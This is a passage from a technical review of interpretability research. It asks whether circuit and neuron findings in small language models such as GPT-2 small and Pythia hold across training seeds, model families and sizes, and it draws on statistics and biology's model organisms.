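| Pythia 6.9B | 357 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 267 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 299 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 330 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(The paper is inconsistent about recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, giving one ablation in its table and eight in part of its text.)

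Ablations in the two families aren't equivalent, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven heads that use it. For name-picking, the single ablation in Qwen2.5 therefore disabled six or seven heads, while Pythia needed only two to five. For induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5 1.5B could have disabled up to 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia 1.4B. Counting heads instead of ablations removes most of Qwen2.5's apparent advantage on these two tasks.

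A large gap remains for factual recall, but the Pythia counts are hard to interpret. Pythia 160M has only 144 heads, so 135 is nearly all of them. If the model still kept more than a fifth of its accuracy with only ten heads left, the procedure may have ranked the important heads last. In Pythia 6.9B, the count went from 4 to 93 when the set of facts changed, a bigger difference than many of those between the families.

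The location of the Qwen2.5 result is another reason for caution. In the 1.5B and 7B models, ablating the same group of heads in the first attention layer was decisive for both name-picking and recall. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing part of it may damage the model's processing of any text.

Measuring the loss on ordinary text helps show whether an ablation has damaged the model in general or mainly the ability being studied. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ablated four first-layer heads in a model with 51 million parameters. Accuracy at retrieving a code word fell from 84% to 15%, while the loss on ordinary text rose only from 1.71 to 1.82. Ablating all 16 heads in that layer gave a similar accuracy of 13% but raised the loss to 3.96, which shows that it did much more general damage.

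Venkatesh didn't report this measure. The study ablated a random head from the middle layers, which caused no damage, but another group of first-layer heads would be a better control. The first-layer result could still reflect a real feature of Qwen2.5, because Choe and colleagues also found signs that early attention is unusually important for recall in that model family.

Pythia 160M was also weak at picking names to begin with. Its logit difference was only 0.29, compared with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, so a small disturbance can count as 80% damage.

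Venkatesh's finding that Pythia 160M has no working induction circuit is probably wrong. The test repeated a single pair of random tokens and measured how well the model predicted the second one. In a similar test by Xu, Pythia 1B predicted the right token only 4% of the time even though it has induction heads. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated five tokens and had the model predict the sixth, Pythia 160M was right at least 92.9% of the time. Venkatesh's results also show a head in layer 8 with a strong induction pattern. The model can copy, but a single repeated pair may not give it enough context to do so.

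Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training method as well as attention. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says a proper test would require training matched models with and without shared keys and values. Venkatesh also gave Pythia sentences to complete but asked Qwen2.5 questions, which could affect both the circuits and the number of facts each model recalled. A first step that requires no new training would be to ablate each head in Qwen2.5 individually and repeat the comparison. For now, the evidence doesn't show that attention design matters more than size.

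### What has carried over so far

Among findings from small models, simple copying has the strongest record of holding in larger ones. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads, which do this copying, in models of very different sizes. The heads were in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers. Xu found that three to six heads were necessary for induction in every model tested, from 124 million to 1 billion parameters. A researcher can expect to find induction heads in a larger model, but should search every layer for them.

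Mechanisms have also appeared in a consistent order during training, at least in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerged in most model sizes soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion. Function vector heads came later still in all seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt checked. All of these models were trained on the same text, so the shared timing may depend on the data. But Xu also found induction heads within the first 2.1% of training in three models of about a billion parameters, two of which were trained on different text from Pythia's.

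Some apparent regularities are less solid. Xu reports that 17% to 19% of heads have an identifiable specialised role in models with 124 to 410 million parameters. But these percentages are similar largely because the study examined only the top-ranked 21% or so of heads in each model, and most of those qualified.

There is much less evidence that mechanisms carry over to larger models for more complicated tasks. The name-picking finding holds in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a companion to Xu's paper, found that models from different families with about a billion parameters use different circuits for tasks that combine several steps. It does not establish whether such differences persist above 70 billion parameters. No one has shown that an explanation of what a component represents carries over as reliably as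 the component's role does, and in Chinchilla that explanation was incomplete even for one model. Comparisons also cannot include models too small to show the behaviour.

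## Checking whether a finding holds across training runs and model families

One way to check a finding is to repeat it on models with the same size, design and training text but a different seed, the random starting point of training. This test is easier to pass than one on a larger model, which differs in many ways at once. If the finding fails even here, it describes one training run, and there is little reason to expect it in another model family.

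Most published results on GPT-2 small come from a single run, the one OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers can now check them on other runs, because a Stanford group has trained five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium from different seeds. Several small Pythia models are also available in versions trained from nine extra seeds.

### Why head numbers don't match between runs

Suppose head 9 in some layer of one copy of GPT-2 small copies names. Head 9 in the same layer of another copy will probably do something else, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. All 12 heads read the same residual stream, and the model adds up their outputs:

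Attention(h) = head₁(h) + head₂(h) + … + head₁₂(h)

A layer adds together the outputs of its attention heads, so swapping two heads in the same layer leaves the model's predictions exactly the same. The 12 heads in one layer have 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings, and training doesn't favor any of them. The same applies to the neurons within an MLP.

Layer numbers are meaningful because each layer uses the output of earlier layers, so swapping layers 3 and 4 would change the model. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a mechanism is in the same layer in two training runs, though it may be in different layers.

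### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes between describing one model and generalising from it. A list of attention head numbers may be enough to describe one model. To generalise, researchers have to say what about those heads should recur in other models, and Trott suggests five possibilities.

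| Correspondence | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Components that pass the same test | Both models have heads that copy the right name |
| Position | The same layer or relative depth | The heads are halfway through a 12-layer model and a 24-layer one |
| Development | The point in training when the mechanism appears | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in both |
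| Relation | How a component interacts with others | In both, induction heads use information from a previous-token head |
| Configuration | A region or shape in the space of weights or internal values | The heads' weights fall in the same region of weight space |

Trott requires only a match in function to say that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the others strengthens the claim, and disagreement can also be informative. Trott says induction heads agree on the first four, although Olsson and colleagues' results show that their positions match only loosely.

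Trott also suggests that mechanisms closely tied to what a model was trained to do are the most likely to recur. Induction heads are an example, because they work directly on tokens, and keeping track of earlier tokens helps a model predict the next one. A mechanism that researchers define by a human concept such as politeness has a weaker link to the training task.

Trott argues that researchers would still need to generalise across models even if automatic tools could soon find the circuits in every new one. They would have a huge number of circuits and would need a way to describe how those circuits agree and differ.

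### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tried out the scheme on heads that attend to the previous token, which are simple and useful enough to expect in almost any language model. The experiment covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 checkpoints from each model's training. Each model read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h was

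R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it. In a three-token sentence, a head that gives 0.9 of its attention from the second token to the first and 0.7 from the third to the second would score 0.8.

In all four sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score (R² = 0.95). Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and reached higher values.

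The timing is less exact than it may look, because there was no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. A head that appeared at step 600 would look the same as one that appeared at step 900. Still, all the models made the change within roughly the first 2% of their 143,000 training steps.

The position of previous-token heads was less consistent. In Pythia 14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly to be near the middle of the network. The results on position also changed when Trott used a different measure of previous-token attention, while the results on timing did not.

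The experiment measured only where the heads attend. It didn't ablate any of them, so it shows that the models develop a shared attention pattern on a shared schedule, but not that they use it for the same purpose.

### Word-sense heads

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a more complicated ability, using context to distinguish a word's meanings. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's internal vectors for the same word in two contexts, and tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The R² was 0.15 for Pythia 14M and 0.52 for Pythia 410M, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people, so Pythia 14M has only a weak version of the ability.

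In the standard release of Pythia 14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the adjective. Disabling them, alone or together, removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than disabling control heads in the same layer.

Rivière and Trott then examined nine other seeds. In all nine, performance and attention to the adjective changed sharply at similar points in training, with the largest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The claim that "layer 3 separates word senses in Pythia 14M" would therefore have been wrong for about half of the seeds.

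This closely resembles the result for previous-token heads and may be largely the same one. The adjective always came directly before the noun, so a head that only attends to the previous token would score highly. When Rivière and Trott changed the wording to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the standard model attended mainly to "of". The other still attended to "friendly", but neither performed well when the clue was a verb or another noun. Rivière and Trott didn't repeat these tests on the nine seeds, so the layer split could be more about previous-token heads than heads that specialise in meaning.

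Pythia 410M had several heads that kept attending to the clue in all the rewordings. Disabling heads in this model had an effect about 30 times smaller, which the researchers attribute partly to overlap among its 384 heads. Someone who tested only the original sentences might have concluded that both model sizes used the same mechanism.

### Universal neurons

Comparing individual neurons shows in finer detail how seeds differ. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through the five Stanford copies of each GPT-2 size. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

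With thousands of candidates, some fairly high correlations will turn up by chance. They therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and calculated

excess = average over the other four copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

A neuron counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons were universal, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. Model size alone does not seem to explain these differences, because Pythia 160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but has about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium.

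Most of the universal neurons were easy to describe. Some fire on a single word, some when the previous token contains a comma, and others in medical text. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that fires on the letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. A neuron's best match in the other model tended to be at a similar depth. Depth can therefore be similar on average across thousands of neurons even when a particular attention head shifts by a layer between models.

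The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and changing it greatly changes how many neurons count as universal. In a follow-up on five seeds of GPT-2 small, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that three-quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. Universal neurons appeared early, and more than 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

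Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others barely changed them. This would be remarkable, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons. Neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so a good check would be to zero equal numbers of universal and other neurons within each layer.

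### How models can share a computation but not neurons

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) suggests that models trained from different seeds can learn much the same thing even if only a few percent of their neurons match. The paper trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds on a sequence with four possible states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The learned weights differed substantially. But in each model's 64-dimensional internal vector, the study found a three-dimensional part that was necessary and sufficient for the task, and these parts encoded the same rules up to a change of coordinates.

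Both results can be true because the same information can be spread over neurons in different ways. Suppose a model tracks 16 independent quantities, each with its own neuron. In a second model, each of 16 neurons carries an equal mixture of all 16 quantities. The correlation between any neuron in the first model and any neuron in the second is then at most

1 / √16 = 0.25

so no neuron would count as universal. Yet both models hold the same 16 numbers, and later weights in the second model can undo the mixing. A comparison of neurons misses this, while a comparison of the whole 16-dimensional space finds it.

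The three small transformers are weak evidence about language models, though, because the task itself may explain why all three needed three dimensions. The probabilities of four states must add up to 1, which leaves only three free numbers, and language has no such obvious limit.

A method that can rotate and rescale one model's internal values before comparing them with another's has many more ways to find a match, so it needs a control, such as an untrained model of the same design. Even if models trained from different random seeds do share a core, researchers can't reuse one model's neuron labels in another.

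### Steering methods in 14 model families

Models from different families differ in much more than the seed, so a method that depends on the details of one model is more likely to fail across families than across seeds. Choe and colleagues' results on recall in Qwen, discussed earlier, are one example. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a few models.

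One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer using the logit lens, and favours tokens whose probability has grown most between the two, on the idea that facts emerge gradually in the later layers. The original study reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

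With the best settings for each model, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. In the models whose layers were examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to jump at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer did little to tell them apart.

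Some of DoLa's original gain came from a scoring error. The study added up DoLa's raw scores over several tokens as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour answers of a particular length. On one TruthfulQA measure, correcting this cut Llama 7B's score with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa. A failure to replicate can therefore come from a problem in the first result as well as from a difference between models.

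The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of function vector heads, and the researcher adds this sum to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the residual stream at one layer on a prompt with examples, and the researcher uses it to replace the residual stream at that layer on a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words, and compared the accuracy with that of the same model given five examples in the prompt.

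| Method | Over 50% of five-example accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Each figure is the share of model-task combinations that passed the threshold. With default settings, function vectors came close to matching the examples in only a fifth of cases. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to about half, but the second row is optimistic because it uses the best result found for each model and task.

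The default settings for function vectors assume that a few heads carry most of the information about a task. This was roughly true for some tasks but not for others. When Mistral 7B v0.3 had to name capitals, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Researchers can check assumptions like this in a new model family before relying on the method.

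Da Silva and colleagues found no single feature of the models' designs that explained the differences between models. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse. The study didn't include controlled training runs, so it doesn't show why the methods transfer unevenly.

A replication in a new model family should report the spread of effects across prompts as well as the mean. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a steering vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts.

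### Circuits that recur but aren't specific

Suppose researchers look for a name-picking circuit in Llama and Qwen and find similar components in both. The models may pick names in the same way, or the researchers may have found components that both models need for almost any text.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were name-picking, addition, Boolean logic, a simple multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components that an attribution method ranked highest. A task's circuit was the set of components in that top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

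They measured consistency by how much of each prompt's circuit was also in the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the damage from different ablations:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

They did this with two attribution methods, relevance patching and a gradient-based method called EAP-IG, and at two levels of detail.

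| Circuit made of | Attribution method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs varied little from prompt to prompt, but ablating the addition circuit hurt performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit did. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task but shared few neurons across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

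Much of the overlap comes from MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. A model can use the same MLP for two tasks but rely on different neurons in it for each. The large share of MLPs also limits what we can conclude from the overlap about the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, which includes no MLPs.

The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits for the same task scored 0.23 on average, lower than the 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits on two different tasks. If one team uses EAP-IG on Llama and another uses relevance patching on Qwen, their circuits may differ mainly because of the methods.

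A comparison between families should therefore use the same method in both and include at least one unrelated task. If the supposed name-picking components in Llama and Qwen are just as important for addition, finding them in both models is little evidence of how either model picks names.

### Which claims the evidence supports

Another common mistake is to claim more than the experiment supports, even about the model it used. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, sorts evidence by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its main example is refusal.

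| Level | Experiment or question | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusal from internal values | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the values changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
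| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's refusals, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as claiming more than the experiments supported. In a typical case, a patching study calls its result "the circuit" for a behaviour, although patching shows only that those components are sufficient to change the output. The estimate depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so it reflects ambiguous wording as much as mistaken conclusions.

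Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without more controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for some questions about neural networks. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same model with and without a particular edit, whereas a doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment. The harder problem is deciding what to replace the original values with and what to hold fixed, because different choices can give different answers.

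Joshi and colleagues also disagree with part of the pragmatic approach that Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend. Success on a proxy task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal, and Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers can't know when it will without some account of why the method works. Function vectors, for example, worked in the original models, but the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task turned out to be false in others.

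Moving from associations to interventions doesn't by itself extend a claim to more models. Trott's experiment covers 36 models but provides only associations, so it supports a fairly broad claim about attention patterns but no claim about what the heads do. Wang and colleagues' study of name-picking used interventions, but on a single training run, so it supports a causal claim only about that run of GPT-2 small. The five Stanford copies could be used to test directly whether the claim holds for the design.

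For that test, researchers could define each role by what a head does, as Tigges and colleagues did, and look for heads that fill those roles in each copy, ignoring the original head numbers. They could then ablate those heads and test each copy on name-picking and an unrelated task. If the ablation damages mainly name-picking in all five copies, the mechanism probably doesn't depend on the seed. If it does so in only two or three, the original finding still holds for OpenAI's model, but not for the GPT-2 small architecture in general.

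## Choosing between one model in depth and many models

Testing a mechanism in all five Stanford copies of GPT-2 small takes time that a researcher could spend learning more about one copy. How to divide that time depends on whether the researcher wants to make a claim about one network or about language models in general.

### Sampling prompts and sampling models

Suppose that ablating a certain kind of attention head lowers the logit difference, and that the size of this effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2 and between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a researcher tests m models with n prompts each, the standard error of the average effect over all models is

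√(0.2² / m + 0.5² / (m × n))

With 1,000 prompts on one model, the error is √(0.04 + 0.00025), or about 0.20. With 200 prompts on each of five models, it is √(0.008 + 0.00025), or about 0.09. Both designs use 1,000 prompts in total, but spreading them over five models more than halves the error.

More prompts wouldn't help the study of one model, because even a million would leave the error at 0.20. With only one model, the researcher also can't measure how much models differ, so they would probably report only the error from the prompts, 0.5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.016. That figure is correct for the one model but about 13 times too small for models in general.

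A similar calculation applies when the result is simply that a mechanism is present. If a share p of all models has the mechanism, the chance that m randomly drawn models all have it is pᵐ. If they all do, the 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.05^(1/m).

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | 95% lower bound on its share of all models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
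| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Finding a mechanism in one model is therefore very weak evidence of how common it is. If only four of five models have the mechanism, instead of all five, the lower bound on how common it is drops from 55% to 34%.

### Why published models are not a random draw

These calculations assume that the researcher picks models at random and that the models are independent. Neither assumption is true. Trott points out that research and commercial interests determine which models exist, so the available ones don't represent the range of possible models. Many are also fine-tuned versions of other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each fine-tuned model to the one it came from.

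Models without a known family connection can still behave alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

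Some of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this in 38 models and still found more agreement than chance would produce. Neither study examined the models' internals, and two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. But the results make it risky to count models from five companies as five independent pieces of evidence.

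If the effects in any two sampled models have correlation r, the first term under the square root grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, and the standard error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The five models then give a less precise estimate than two independent models would.

Comparing models in pairs produces more comparisons but doesn't enlarge the sample of models. Tieman and Markou studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs. Because each model appears in 37 of those pairs, they calculated their uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs. Similarly, a researcher who compares circuits between every pair of ten models has 45 comparisons but still only ten models.

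The supply of independent models is also limited. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) counts only about 20 major research groups as independent lineages. Even if a researcher found a mechanism in one model from each group, and those models were a random sample of all present and future ones, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of models with the mechanism would be 86%.

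### What biologists have gained from the fly and the worm

Biologists have faced a similar choice for more than a century, and they learned much of what they know about heredity and development from a few species that they call model organisms. *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) distinguishes the target of such research, the phenomenon under study, from its scope, the range of organisms to which the results should apply. For example, a study of frogs might have respiration as its target and mammals as its scope. A study of name-picking in GPT-2 small should likewise state both its target, name-picking, and its scope, the other models to which the result should apply.

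Ankeny and Leonelli argue that a convenient species becomes a model organism only when a research community develops standard strains and shared databases for it and aims to understand the whole organism. GPT-2 small has much of this. Researchers everywhere download the same weights, so their copies of the model vary less than flies of any one strain.

Research on fruit flies shows how tools and results accumulate. Levy and Currie's *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* describes how Thomas Hunt Morgan's group started with wild flies in the early twentieth century and used them to work out how to map genes on chromosomes. Later researchers built on this work and can now switch on almost any fly gene at a chosen time and place. One of their methods for doing so also works in frogs, zebrafish and mice, so years of work on one species made others easier to study.

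The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped every connection between them. The map alone wasn't enough to explain the worm's behaviour, just as having all of GPT-2's weights isn't enough to explain its predictions. According to the Picower Institute, a neuroscience centre at MIT, Steven Flavell's laboratory spent a decade studying one chemical, serotonin. It found that hungry worms stop at food because a neuron called NSM releases serotonin, which inhibits the neurons that control movement. The laboratory then established how each of the worm's six serotonin receptors responds and which neurons carry them. These partial explanations constrain each other, because any proposed role for NSM has to fit the receptors on the neurons it affects.

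Earlier results on GPT-2 small can also help test new theories. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used four models about 100 times larger to develop a theory of how models respond to ablation, then tested it on GPT-2 small's name-picking circuit. It swapped the outputs of two name mover heads between prompts at seven strengths, using 300 pairs of prompts at each strength. Other researchers had already established what the heads in the circuit do, so the paper couldn't assign them roles that suited its theory.

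Studying the same model repeatedly also exposes mistakes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 32 variants of four tasks, including seven variants of name-picking that changed details such as the number of people or the grammar. A circuit from one variant worked for another variant of the same task in fewer than half of the pairs tested. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the circuit of Wang and colleagues reproduces GPT-2 small's errors as well as its right answers. If researchers had moved to a new model after each study, they would have many circuits but few such checks.

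### What takes the place of common descent

Biologists have good reason to extrapolate from flies to people because, as Levy and Currie explain, related species often keep features inherited from a common ancestor, especially basic ones. GPT-2 and Llama have no common ancestor, because each began training from its own random weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) discusses the lack of shared ancestry as an objection to using neural networks as stand-ins for animals or people. The objection is weaker when one language model stands in for another, because the two have similar designs and training, but researchers still need some reason to expect the same mechanism in both.

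Fine-tuned models do literally descend from earlier models, since they start with those models' weights. Using models' behaviour but not their release dates, *LLM DNA* (2025) generally recovered the order in which model families developed. Inherited weights are a reason to expect a mechanism found in a base model to appear in its instruction-tuned version, but not in a model trained from scratch.

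Separately trained models can resemble each other because their training conditions were similar, much as eyes evolved independently in vertebrates and octopuses. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in every language model examined, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A pattern that repeats every 10 could help a model keep track of a number's last digit.

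To test whether the pattern meant that a network represented a number's last digit in a usable way, researchers trained three kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same text. They then used probes to read the last digit from each number's vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and a newer design called Gated DeltaNet scored 78. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance even though its pattern was stronger than the transformer's. Someone who compared only the patterns would have wrongly concluded that all three networks represented the last digit in a usable way.

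Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to find the cause. When they replaced every number with a random one, preserving only each number's overall frequency, the transformer still developed the repeating patterns, but the probe's accuracy at reading the last digit fell to chance. The patterns needed only the number frequencies, while a readable last digit also depended on the surrounding text, the network's design and the training algorithm. When these conditions were right, the result held in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

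This suggests that the best substitute for common descent is a tested account of what causes a mechanism to develop. If researchers know which conditions produce it, they can check whether another model had them. Similarity between two models' internal values is weaker evidence, because it can come from the models' design rather than from their having learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612.

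Even models that learn the same algorithm may represent it differently. Barez and colleagues call this weak universality, and use strong universality for cases where the representations also converge. Under weak universality, a researcher could expect another model to detect repeated names but would have to find the relevant heads and directions again in that model.

Biologists also extrapolate without relying on ancestry. Levy and Currie describe how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in detail how the nerve impulse works in squid. Hodgkin and Huxley thought it probably worked the same way in other animals because sodium and potassium were already known to have similar effects on many kinds of nerve. Interpretability researchers could copy this by combining a detailed study of one model with a quick behavioural test of many. For example, repeating the right name makes GPT-2 small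 more likely to pick the wrong one. If 20 other models made the same kind of error, that would be some evidence that they also rely on detecting repetition. The test wouldn't require access to the models' internal values.

### What a single subject can hide

The fly and the worm also show why findings from one model may not generalise. Ankeny and Leonelli note that both are highly specialised and that their genes often differ greatly from the corresponding mammalian genes. Biologists chose them partly for convenience, and Levy and Currie report the criticism that convenient species tend to lack common features of life, such as complex life cycles. GPT-2 small is convenient for similar reasons and lacks many features of current models.

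OpenAI's GPT-2 small may be unusual even among models of its own design. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared name-picking in this model and the five Stanford copies, scoring sets of attention heads by how sufficient they were for the behaviour. The paper tested every pair of heads. In each Stanford copy, exactly one pair scored above 0.9. In OpenAI's model, no pair scored above 0.466, and it took three heads to reach 0.9.

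The general finding that a few heads are enough held in all six models, but someone who studied only OpenAI's model would have wrongly expected the others to need three heads. The seed may not be the cause of this difference, because the Stanford group also used a different training recipe and trained on OpenWebText, a public recreation of OpenAI's training text.

Studying only GPT-2 small can also make a method look more successful than it is. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* tried to reverse each model's choice of name by changing its internal values. One method used a single direction, the difference between the average values for two sets of prompts. On a scale from 0 (the answer was completely reversed) to 1 (it didn't change), this method scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small, a partial success. It scored above 0.94 in GPT-2 medium and large, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5,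 which means it had almost no effect.

Relying on one well-known model can also make tests of new methods less reliable. Many researchers test their methods against the published name-picking circuit, so a mistake in the circuit could affect all of those tests. And because the circuit is famous, an AI agent that appears to discover it in GPT-2 small may just be remembering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit from memory, including the numbers of some heads. Memory would help an agent less with one of the Stanford copies, because the published head numbers don't apply to them.

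Studying many models can also make an explanation simpler. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common. A general account of name-picking could, for example, leave out whether a model uses two heads or three.

Researchers can get this variety without giving up their field's standard subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey of the journal *Genetics*, which found that only 25% of articles in 2010 used species other than the standard model organisms, but those articles covered 75% of the diversity of species. If a quarter of interpretability studies used less familiar models, they could similarly broaden the range of language models studied.

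### The cost of larger models

A larger model needs more memory for its weights and more computation for each token, and it usually has more components to test. The table assumes two bytes of memory and two arithmetic operations per parameter. The layer and head counts come from *Model Selection Guide*, an online guide for interpretability researchers.

| Model | Memory for weights | Operations per token | Attention heads | Pairs of heads |
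|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 GB | 0.25 billion | 144 | 10,296 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.8 GB | 0.8 billion | 384 | 73,536 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.1 GB | 3.1 billion | 1,200 | 719,400 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 13.8 GB | 13.8 billion | 1,024 | 523,776 |

Ablating attention heads in pairs matters because ablating them one at a time can miss backup heads. Testing every pair on 100 prompts of 20 tokens would take under two minutes for GPT-2 small and about 80 hours for Pythia 6.9B, using a graphics processor that sustains 50 trillion operations per second. The larger model has 56 times as many parameters and 51 times as many pairs, so the experiment requires about 2,800 times as much computation.

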